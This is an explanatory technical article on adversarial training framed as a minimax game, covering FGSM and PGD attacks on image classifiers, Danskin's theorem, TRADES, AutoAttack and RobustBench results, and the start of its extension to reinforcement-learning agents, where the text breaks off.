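# Adversarial training as a minimax game, from image classifiers to reinforcement learning agents

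## The two-player game and the agents it is applied to

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs that an attacker has altered, each within a fixed limit, to make the model fail. The training procedure searches for the alteration that harms the current model's performance most, adjusts the model to cope with it, and repeats. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of several classes, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave it what became its standard form. Others then applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act in a game, a simulator or a machine.

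### One attacked image

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a learned weight, adds the results, and answers "3" or "7" depending on which side of a threshold the sum falls. It was wrong on 1.6% of ordinary digits. They then changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), raising or lowering each one to push the sum towards the wrong answer. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much easily.

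Such a small change has a large effect because the shifts it causes in the weighted sum all go the same way. The images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the weights have average size m, each altered pixel shifts the sum by about 0.25m, for a total of 196m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel; with weights of equal size, they would typically shift the sum by about 7m, roughly 1/28 as much as the attack.

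Deeper networks have the same weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network, gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel's value by at most the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Training with random noise hardly helped. Two digit-reading networks trained that way misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained on clean images. Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

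An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, chosen to make the model fail and kept within a stated limit. The perturbation set contains every change the attacker may make. The budget, ε, determines the size of this set, usually by capping how much any one pixel or other coordinate may change. In the digit example, ε was 0.25.

### Who moves first

Adversarial training can be described as a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker, in which whatever one gains, the other loses. The defender picks a model. The attacker sees it and picks the perturbation that most increases the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. This order of moves matches practice, since a model in use stays fixed while attackers study it.

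The order also decides the outcome. Suppose the defender has only two models to choose from and the attacker only two attacks, and the defender's losses are these:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the defender commits first, the attacker uses Attack B against Model 1 or Attack A against Model 2, and the defender loses 1 either way. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the model that the attack cannot hurt and loses 0. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose the model and the attacker has to act before seeing the result, the average loss is 0.5 whichever attack is used. If the attacker sees the result first, the loss is 1 again.

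Moving first is never an advantage in a zero-sum game, and Karlin and Peres (2015) note in *Game Theory, Alive* that without randomness it is usually a handicap. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the handicap disappears when each player has finitely many options and may randomise. There is then a value (0.5 in the table) that each side can secure on average, even if the other side knows its probabilities.

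A real classifier game has infinitely many options, so the theorem does not settle it. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied the version in which neither side randomises and the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images. The attacker's best reply is to alter only the images near the boundary between two classes, moving them across it. The classifier's best reply is then to relabel the strips next to the boundary, but this defeats the old attack, so the attacker needs a new one. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so they conclude that no single deterministic classifier is the most robust against every attack.

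Their remedy was to pick at random from a mixture of classifiers. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, the mixture kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. These figures cover only the attacks they tried, and a mixture is harder to attack well than a single network, so the true margin may be smaller. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that when both classifier and attacker may randomise, moving second gives no advantage in this game either.

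Standard adversarial training produces one fixed model, which gives the adversary the advantage of moving second. The benefit is a guarantee that if the loss is small under the worst allowed perturbation, it is small under all of them. Nobody can find the worst perturbation exactly for a large network, so training usually approximates it with FGSM, which takes a single step in the most damaging direction, or PGD, which takes many small steps.

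### Wald, Nature and the uncertainty set

Choosing against the worst case is an older idea than machine learning. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, had defined loss functions and minimax decision rules by 1939, according to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*. His book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) made the game explicit. It considers an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods after testing a sample, without knowing what share of the batch is defective. Nature chooses the share, and the inspector chooses a rule for deciding. A minimax rule makes the greatest expected loss, over everything Nature might have chosen, as low as possible.

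Wald acknowledged the weak point of the analogy, writing that we "can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the loss, though he thought it perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if it did. His reservation doesn't apply to defenses against a real attacker, but it does apply when researchers use an attacker as a stand-in for friction, wind or a dirty camera lens, none of which is trying to do harm. A model trained for the worst case of these conditions may lose performance by guarding against combinations that never occur.

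Robust optimisation turned the same attitude into an engineering method. Its users specify an uncertainty set, the range of values they want to be safe against, and look for a solution that works for every value in the set. They do not assume that they know how probable those values are. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) stresses that the user has to supply this set. The perturbation set in adversarial training is an uncertainty set, so the user has to supply it too.

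The link to neural networks came in stages. Goodfellow and colleagues already described their training as learning to play an adversarial game. The following year, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, identified adversarial training with robust optimisation and alternated between finding perturbations and updating the network. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) set out its own min-max formulation. Mądry and colleagues took up the existing formula, which they trace to Wald. Their contribution was largely to show by experiment that good approximate solutions could be found for deep networks.

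### What an agent does

A classifier gives one answer per input, while an agent has to act repeatedly as its environment changes. The terms are easiest to learn from a toy example.

Suppose a cleaning robot has a battery that holds two units of charge. The *state* is the true condition of the environment, here whether the battery is full, half full or empty. The *observation* is what the agent receives, here the reading on a battery gauge. At each step the robot picks an *action*, either cleaning or recharging, and gets a *reward*, a number that scores the step. Cleaning uses one unit of charge. With a full battery, it gives a reward of 1. With a half-full battery, it gives a reward of −10 and ends the run, because the battery is then empty. Recharging fills the battery and gives a reward of 0.

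A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. A sensible policy for the robot is to clean when the gauge reads full and recharge when it reads half. The *discounted return* is the sum of all rewards in a run, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts full and follows the sensible policy collects 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + ..., or about 5.26.

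The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Full charge has value 5.26. Half charge has value 0.9 × 5.26, or 4.74, because the robot must first spend a step recharging. An *action value*, written Q, gives the expected return from taking a particular first action in a state and then following the policy. At half charge, recharging has value 4.74 and cleaning has value −10.

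In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these quantities. Two algorithms appear throughout the work on attacks. DQN (deep Q-network) learns action values and picks the action with the highest value. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly, making actions that led to higher returns more likely. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that methods like DQN generally do best with a short list of possible actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, while methods like PPO suit continuous actions, such as the force on a joint.

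### From lowest loss to highest return

The classifier's game, as Mądry and colleagues write it, and the agent's game, as Wu and colleagues write it, look like this:

$$\text{classifier:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$$\text{agent:}\quad \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ J(\pi,\delta)$$

In the upper line, θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation, S for the perturbation set, L for the loss, and E for the average over images. In the lower line, π is the policy, Δ the perturbation set, and J the expected return. The attacker's inner problem is to find the most damaging perturbation for the current model, and the defender's outer problem is to update the model against it.

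The min and max swap places because a defender wants low loss but high return, and an attacker wants the opposite. Negating the return turns the lower line into a min-max problem like the upper one, with the defender still committing first. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) use both conventions in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, writing robust control as a min-max problem over costs and their own training objective as a max-min problem over rewards.

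A less obvious difference is where the attacker's choice appears. In the upper line it is inside the average, so each image gets its own worst perturbation and the images do not affect one another. An agent's run cannot be split into independent parts like this, because what the attacker does at one step changes which states come later, so δ has to stand for a whole plan of attack.

Suppose the attacker can misreport the robot's gauge by one unit. The robot cleans on full charge and earns 1, but the gauge still reads full, so it cleans again and runs flat. Its return falls from 5.26 without an attacker (its *natural return*) to 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 (its *return under attack*). Among fixed rules that use only the current reading, the best against this attacker is to recharge at every step, which gives a return of 0, but the robot then never cleans. A robot that could remember its last action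 could ignore the gauge and alternate between cleaning and recharging. Schott and colleagues warn more generally that as the perturbation set grows very large, training drives the policy towards choosing all actions with equal probability.

### Where an attacker can act

An image classifier has one opening, the image. An agent has at least four.

| Point of attack | What the attacker changes | The cleaning robot |
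|---|---|---|
| Observations | What the agent sees; the true state stays as it was | The gauge reads full at half charge |
| Actions | The command on its way from agent to environment | The robot chooses to recharge and the motors receive an order to clean |
| Dynamics | What an action does to the environment | Cleaning drains two units |
| An opponent's moves | Only the attacker's own behaviour, within the rules | A second robot parks on the charger |

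Schott and colleagues group attacks on actions with attacks on dynamics, since both change what follows from the agent's choice. An attack on observations affects the rest of the run only if the false reading changes the agent's decision, whereas a shove to a robot or another car swerving into the agent's lane alters the next state directly. A researcher only has to edit the numbers passing between agent and simulator to alter observations or actions, but has to change the simulator itself to alter the dynamics.

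The formula fits the case of an opponent least well, because no ε limits the size of a legal move and the perturbation set is everything the rules of the game allow. Wu and colleagues also include attacks on the reward signal and on the model itself. Tampering with rewards corrupts learning, but a trained agent no longer uses rewards to choose its actions, so this is a different problem from the robustness of a trained policy.

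### What changes when decisions follow one another

An altered picture of a 3 is still a 3, so the attacker knows which answer to push the classifier away from and the trainer knows which answer to teach it. An agent's training doesn't supply the correct action for each state, so attackers use a substitute goal, such as making the agent choose an action other than the one it prefers. This can be a poor guide to damage because it counts every wrong action equally. Tricking the robot into recharging when it is already full lowers its expected return by about 0.5, while tricking it into cleaning at half charge lowers it by almost 15.

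An agent's errors also compound. A classifier that fails on one image in twenty under attack is still right 95% of the time, and a failure on one image does not affect the next. An agent with an independent 5% chance of a fatal error at each step has only about a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps. Milder errors affect later steps too, because they leave the agent in situations it may have rarely seen in training. Wu and colleagues point out that the harm may take several steps to appear, which makes attacks harder to design and measure.

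Classifiers and agents also differ in their training data. A classifier learns from a fixed collection of images, which remain available however hard the attacker distorts them, whereas an agent learns from the runs its own policy produces, so an attacker who changes its behaviour also changes its training data. If early attacks teach the robot never to clean, it stops reaching half charge and gathers no further experience of what to do there. A strong attacker can therefore leave an agent worse trained as well as more cautious, and a low return after adversarial training is not enough to tell which has happened.

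## Image classifiers trained against projected gradient attacks

Mądry and colleagues called the classifier's min-max formula a saddle point problem because its solution is a minimum over the parameters θ and a maximum over the perturbation δ. The defender minimises the adversarial loss, which is the average loss after the attacker has altered every image. Mądry's group used an ℓ∞ ball as the perturbation set S, meaning that the attacker could make any change that moves no pixel by more than ε. The loss L was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

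The attacker's maximization and the defender's minimization both look hard, because a deep network's loss has many local maxima and minima where either search can stop short of the best solution. Earlier researchers had responded by treating the network as linear near each image, which reduces the attacker's search to a single step.

### One step on a linear model

Suppose a classifier gives a two-pixel image x the score w·x, with weights w = (2, −1), and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The image x = (0.5, 0.1) has the label +1. Its score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the classifier classifies it correctly with a margin of 0.9.

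An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1 should lower the first pixel, which has a positive weight, and raise the second, which has a negative one. The image becomes (0.4, 0.2) and the margin falls to 0.6. With a budget of 0.4, the image becomes (0.1, 0.5) and the margin falls to −0.3, so the classifier misclassifies it. In general, the worst change within a budget of ε reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that is 3ε, so the classifier fails once ε exceeds 0.3.

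FGSM finds this change with one calculation:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows how the loss responds to each pixel. FGSM uses only the sign of each response, moving every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. In a linear model those signs stay the same however far the image moves, so this single step is the best possible attack within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, and *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) derives the same result for linear regression.

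Knowing the worst attack in advance removes the inner problem altogether. For logistic regression with labels +1 and −1 and an offset b, adversarial training amounts to minimising the average of

$$\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1-y(w\cdot x+b))\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compared this with L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Weight decay penalises large weights however well the classifier does, whereas the adversarial term fades once the classifier has a wide margin, because it is inside the loss function. When they trained deeper networks on handwritten digits, an adversarial budget of 0.25 worked well, but a weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left more than 5% error on the training set.

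### Many steps on a deep network

In a deep network, the sign of the loss gradient can change as a pixel moves. Suppose the loss rises from 1.0 to 1.4 as the pixel uses the first 40% of its budget, then falls to 0.8 at the full budget. FGSM measures the slope only at the start and then moves the pixel by the full budget, so it reduces the loss from 1.0 to 0.8. An attacker who moves 10% of the budget at a time and checks the slope after each move would stay near the peak.

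Real networks do bend in this way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses significantly more pieces than a path in a random direction. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. FGSM is still useful against undefended networks. It cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' larger photograph classifier from 95.2% to 32.7%, though an attack with 20 steps cut it to 3.5%.

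That attack was PGD, which repeats the update

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the perturbation set if a step has taken it outside. For an ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each pixel. In the linear example, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, the first pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.46, 0.42 and 0.38, and the projection moves it back to 0.40. Once a pixel reaches its limit, it stays there unless its gradient changes sign, while the other pixels keep moving.

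Training puts this attack inside the ordinary training loop:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Run PGD for K steps on each image to raise its loss.
3. Compute the network's loss on the attacked images and adjust its parameters to lower that loss.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

Each attack step takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training with K attack steps per update takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues saved some computation by running PGD from only one starting point per image, because each image gets a new random start the next time it appears in training.

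### A hundred thousand starting points

PGD can still stop at a local maximum below the highest possible loss, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. They used images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for any one image fell in a narrow range without extreme outliers, and they were much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

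The runs reached different local maxima of the loss. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, and the perturbations were nearly orthogonal. The loss dipped along the line between two maxima. An image therefore has many different worst or nearly worst perturbations, and PGD usually finds one that is about as damaging as the rest.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They compared this with cryptography, which aims for security against attackers with limited computing power. The restarts give this conjecture only partial support, because every run used the same search method and loss function, and a different search might reach peaks that all of them missed. Even among PGD runs, the starting point sometimes mattered,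 since using 20 starting points instead of one lowered the accuracy of their adversarially trained digit network from 93.2% to 90.4%.

### Results on digits and photographs

The main experiments used these settings, with attackers who had full access to the network:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.3 (pixels from 0 to 1) | 8 (pixels from 0 to 255) |
| Attack in training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 7 steps of 2 |
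| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Clean accuracy, PGD training | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under the training attack | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy under the most damaging attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The most damaging attacks were PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, and PGD with 20 steps on CIFAR-10. Attackers who could not see the network had to design their perturbations on a separately trained copy. Their attacks did less damage, leaving accuracy at 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10.

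The MNIST budget of 0.3 is almost ten times larger than 8/255 (about 0.03), yet the digit network lost much less accuracy. Its first layer suggests why, since the trained network used only three of the 32 filters there, and each had shrunk to a threshold that ignores pixel values below a certain level. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1. An attack can raise a blank pixel to 0.3 or lower an inked one to 0.7, so a threshold at 0.5 removes the perturbation completely. Photographs contain many intermediate shades, so no such threshold exists for them.

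The thresholds weren't enough on their own, however. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand but didn't train it adversarially, PGD fooled it on every test image.

On MNIST, an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, which makes the task impossible. Shaham and colleagues nevertheless reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7, which was possible only because they tested with FGSM, a one-step attack, alone. Mądry and colleagues used this result to show how misleading one-step tests can be.

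### Training on the one-step attack

FGSM is also a poor attack to train on when ε is large. Mądry and colleagues compared three kinds of training on CIFAR-10, using a standard network and a version with layers ten times as wide:

| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM images | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
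| Standard | PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones. The attacker uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation, an effect known as label leaking. The networks misclassified every image attacked with PGD, which produces more varied perturbations. The problem is milder for small perturbation budgets, because the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds nearly the same perturbation as many steps.

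PGD training also needs a large network. A simple line may separate two sets of points, but a boundary that leaves room for a box around every point has to be more complicated. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but with PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks learned to resist the attack, and the adversarial loss fell as their size grew.

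On CIFAR-10, the extra width mainly restored clean accuracy. The wide PGD-trained network was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than the standard-width one on clean images, but only 2.1 points more accurate under the 20-step attack.

### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

The training loop lowers the loss on the attacked image as if the perturbation were fixed. This shortcut needs justifying because changing the network's parameters also changes the worst perturbation, so the update might in principle make the network worse against the next attack.

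Danskin's theorem, published in 1966, gives conditions under which the shortcut is correct. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one image with perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be the largest value of g over all allowed perturbations. If g changes smoothly with θ and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

The defender can therefore find the worst perturbation δ*, hold it fixed, and update θ using the gradient of the loss at δ*. A small change in θ may shift the worst perturbation slightly, but the shift has a negligible effect on the loss because δ* already maximizes the loss over the allowed set.

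Deep networks violate these conditions in several ways. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and the switch between the two creates kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues replied that the kinks take up no volume, so training should practically never land on one. PGD also finds only local maxima, so they applied the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which the local maximum is the global maximum. The update then lowers the loss for an attacker confined to that set, but is not guaranteed to lower it for attacks outside the set. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a more general form of the theorem can handle kinks, but still needs at least one optimal perturbation. If the attacker finds only a worse one, the resulting gradient can be zero and training stops.

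A more serious difficulty arises when several perturbations tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues stated that the gradient at any of them, if it isn't zero, shows how to lower the worst-case loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed that this is false. Volkan Cevher, a coauthor, gives a small counterexample in his slides for a talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, where the defender chooses θ and the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of 0, so they all tie. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the defender lowers θ, say to −0.1. The worst-case loss, which the attacker now reaches with δ = −1, has risen from 0 to 0.1.

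The original proof showed that moving with the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and relied on the inference that moving against it must lower the loss. This inference can fail when perturbations tie for the highest loss, because moving in either direction can then raise the loss of one of them.

In Cevher's example θ was already at its best value, so the defender had nothing to gain. With two parameters, the shortcut can miss an improvement. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and their gradients with respect to the parameters are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Training on the first moves the parameters along (−1, −2). To a first approximation, a small step of size s in that direction lowers the loss under the first perturbation by 5s but raises it under the second by 3s, so the worst-case loss rises. Moving along (−1, 0) lowers both losses by s. The defender can find this direction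 by averaging the two gradients, but not by using only one of them.

Latorre and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method gathers several adversarial versions of the same input and looks for the weighted average of their gradients that best approximates the direction of steepest descent.

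Near-ties seem to be common. Mądry and colleagues found many distinct perturbations with almost the same loss when they restarted their attack, and Cevher's slides report the same pattern. This result made the attacker's problem look manageable, but it also weakens the justification for the defender's update. The practical effect appears to be limited. Latorre and colleagues' method improved robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable on CIFAR-10, but PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a standard technique for rescaling a network's internal signals. They said that current theory could not explain why.

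### An attacker with a different objective

The attacker may also be maximizing the wrong loss function. The defender cares about how many images the network gets wrong, but this count changes in whole-number steps and has no useful gradient, so both players use cross-entropy instead. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that cross-entropy is reasonable for the defender but wrong for the attacker.

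With suitable scaling, cross-entropy is never smaller than the classification error it replaces, so a defender who makes it small also makes the error small, but an attacker who makes it large does not necessarily cause an error. For example, suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations in a problem with ten classes. Under the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09, and the other eight 0.10 each. The network still chooses the correct class, although the cross-entropy is 2.21. Under the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and one wrong class gets 0.51, so the network is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker maximising cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation and fail to cause an error.

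Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the margin by which some wrong class beats the correct one. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the most successful result. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255. A network trained with 10-step PGD was 46.7% accurate under 10-step PGD but 43.6% accurate under 10-step BETA, so the standard attack had missed some errors. But when Mądry and colleagues attacked their own CIFAR-10 network with a margin-based loss, it did slightly less damage than ordinary PGD, leaving 46.8% accuracy compared with 45.8%. The effect of the attack's objective seems to depend on the network and the details of the search.

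### TRADES and the cost in clean accuracy

PGD training uses only attacked images, so the defender cannot choose how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates the two goals:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, p_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one. The second term is zero if the network assigns the same probabilities throughout the perturbation set, even if they favor the wrong class. The number β sets how much weight the defender puts on this consistency. The attacker uses the network's output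 on the clean image, not the correct label. Researchers later used a similar penalty to keep an agent's choice of action steady when its observations change.

In Robey and colleagues' comparison, TRADES reached 47.8% accuracy under 40-step PGD, against 45.9% for PGD training, but was about two points less accurate on clean images. Under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, PGD training did better, with 44.4% against 43.3% for TRADES. These figures come from one network design and one setting of the trade-off, so they don't show which method is better in general.

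A robust classifier may have to give up some clean accuracy. Suppose, for example, that each image has two features. The first always points to the right label, but its size is only 0.05. The second has a size of 1 and points to the right label 90% of the time. A classifier that is right on every clean image has to follow the first feature whenever the two disagree. An attacker who can change a feature by up to 0.1 can reverse the first feature on any image, so this classifier gets every attacked image wrong. A classifier that uses only the second feature is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack.

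*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues) analyses the problem much more generally for linear classifiers. It derives an exact description of the classifier that adversarial training produces when the numbers of features and training examples both become very large, and uses it to study how the trade-off depends on the geometry of the data and of the attack.

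It is hard to tell from published rankings how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) aims to measure the reduction by comparing robust models with ordinary ones, but warns that differences between rankings also reflect different network designs. Mądry and colleagues avoided this problem by training the same wide network with and without adversarial training, which lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points.

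### Two kinds of overfitting

Because PGD takes a lot of computation, researchers kept returning to one-step training, often adding a random start to make the attacks more varied. Such training can go well for some time, but then the network quickly loses almost all its accuracy against PGD while remaining highly accurate against FGSM. Researchers call this *catastrophic overfitting* because the network has fitted only the one-step attack.

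Robey and colleagues' results show the size of the collapse. They saved each network twice, once at its best point on separate validation images and once at the end of training. Accuracy under 10-step PGD was:

| Training method | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.6% | 1.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.7% | 39.9% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.9% | 42.3% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.7% | 45.4% |

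At its best, the FGSM-trained network was only four points behind the PGD-trained one, even though each of its updates took about a fifth as much computation. Mądry and colleagues' 0.0% for FGSM training therefore probably came from networks that had already collapsed.

One-step training is harder to keep from collapsing at larger perturbation budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares 10-step PGD training with N-FGSM, which adds random noise before its single step. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, N-FGSM's accuracy under attack was within about one point of PGD training's for budgets up to 16/255. At 32/255, N-FGSM fell to 0.0%, while PGD training reached 4.1% and a version of N-FGSM with a penalty against the collapse reached 3.5%.

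PGD training has a slower problem, *robust overfitting*, which Rice and colleagues described in 2020. Training usually proceeds in stages, each with smaller parameter updates than the last. In Robey and colleagues' run, accuracy on attacked test images jumped when the updates first became smaller, after 100 passes through the data, and then declined for the rest of training. The table shows a loss of almost seven points. Clean accuracy fell by only half a point, so a researcher watching only clean accuracy would have missed the larger decline. The attack used in training was still working, but the network was learning to resist attacks on its training images in ways that did not carry over to new images.

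The simplest remedy is to stop training early, when accuracy on attacked validation images is highest. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this in 2014, after noticing that error on attacked validation images kept changing after error on clean ones had levelled off.

Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the attacker's use of cross-entropy, and their BETA-trained network lost only 0.3 points of accuracy between its peak and the end of training. This evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because the PGD-trained network lost only 1.7 points under APGD, and with early stopping the two methods reached nearly the same accuracy. A network trained with a 20-step version of BETA lost 1.3 points under 10-step PGD, so the decline did not always disappear.

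### AutoAttack and RobustBench

All these accuracy figures are upper limits, because a better attack might find more errors. They are most likely to be too high when a defence makes gradients uninformative. PGD then fails to find perturbations that would fool the network, so the network looks robust when it isn't.

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test that gives researchers less freedom to choose attacks that suit their defences. It combines four attacks and counts an image as a success only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a margin-based loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. Croce and Hein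 applied the test to more than 50 published defences, and according to *Auto-ART* (2026), it showed that the reported robustness was more than ten percentage points too high in most cases.

PGD training resisted attacks much better. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement*, a CIFAR-10 network trained with 10-step PGD kept 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The same method gave 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing.

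The RobustBench leaderboard ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* counts 98 robust models there for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. In a copy of the table from about 2024, on the page *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website, the top two networks have robust accuracies of 71.1% and 70.7%. Both have clean accuracy of about 93%, almost six points above Mądry and colleagues' wide network. To reach these accuracies, each network trained on 50 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs.

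Robey and colleagues ran BETA on nine of the leading models and found accuracy within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's for each. BETA took 30 steps from a single start, while AutoAttack used four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. Because the attacks have different designs, their close agreement is some evidence that the evaluations behind these rankings did not miss large numbers of errors.

More data and larger networks should improve robustness further, up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that robustness on CIFAR-10 rose with both. The reported ceiling of about 90% is an extrapolation, far above the accuracies on the leaderboard. Robustness levels off partly because some attacked images no longer look like their original class, and people misclassify them too. Better synthetic images also let researchers reach a given level of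 robustness with less computation.

Scaling up does not protect against attacks outside the chosen perturbation set. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data* also describes attacks that shift an image's hue and saturation while preserving its brightness, which can reduce the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers to below 10%. Such a shift can easily change pixel values by more than 8/255. In a broader test that *Auto-ART* summarises, Dai and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths against 16 defended models. The models did worse than random guessing when judged by the worst result across all the attacks.

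## Atari and robot-control agents trained on attacked observations

The first attempts to train agents under attack date from 2017, the same year as Mądry and colleagues' work on images, and most used the older one-step attack, FGSM. Both FGSM and PGD need a correct label, which an agent's observations lack, so researchers first had to decide what the attack should use instead.

### The agent's own choice as the label

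In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used FGSM with the action that the trained policy ranked highest as the correct label. FGSM changes the observation in one step to make that action less likely. They assumed that the policy plays well, so driving it away from that action should usually do harm.

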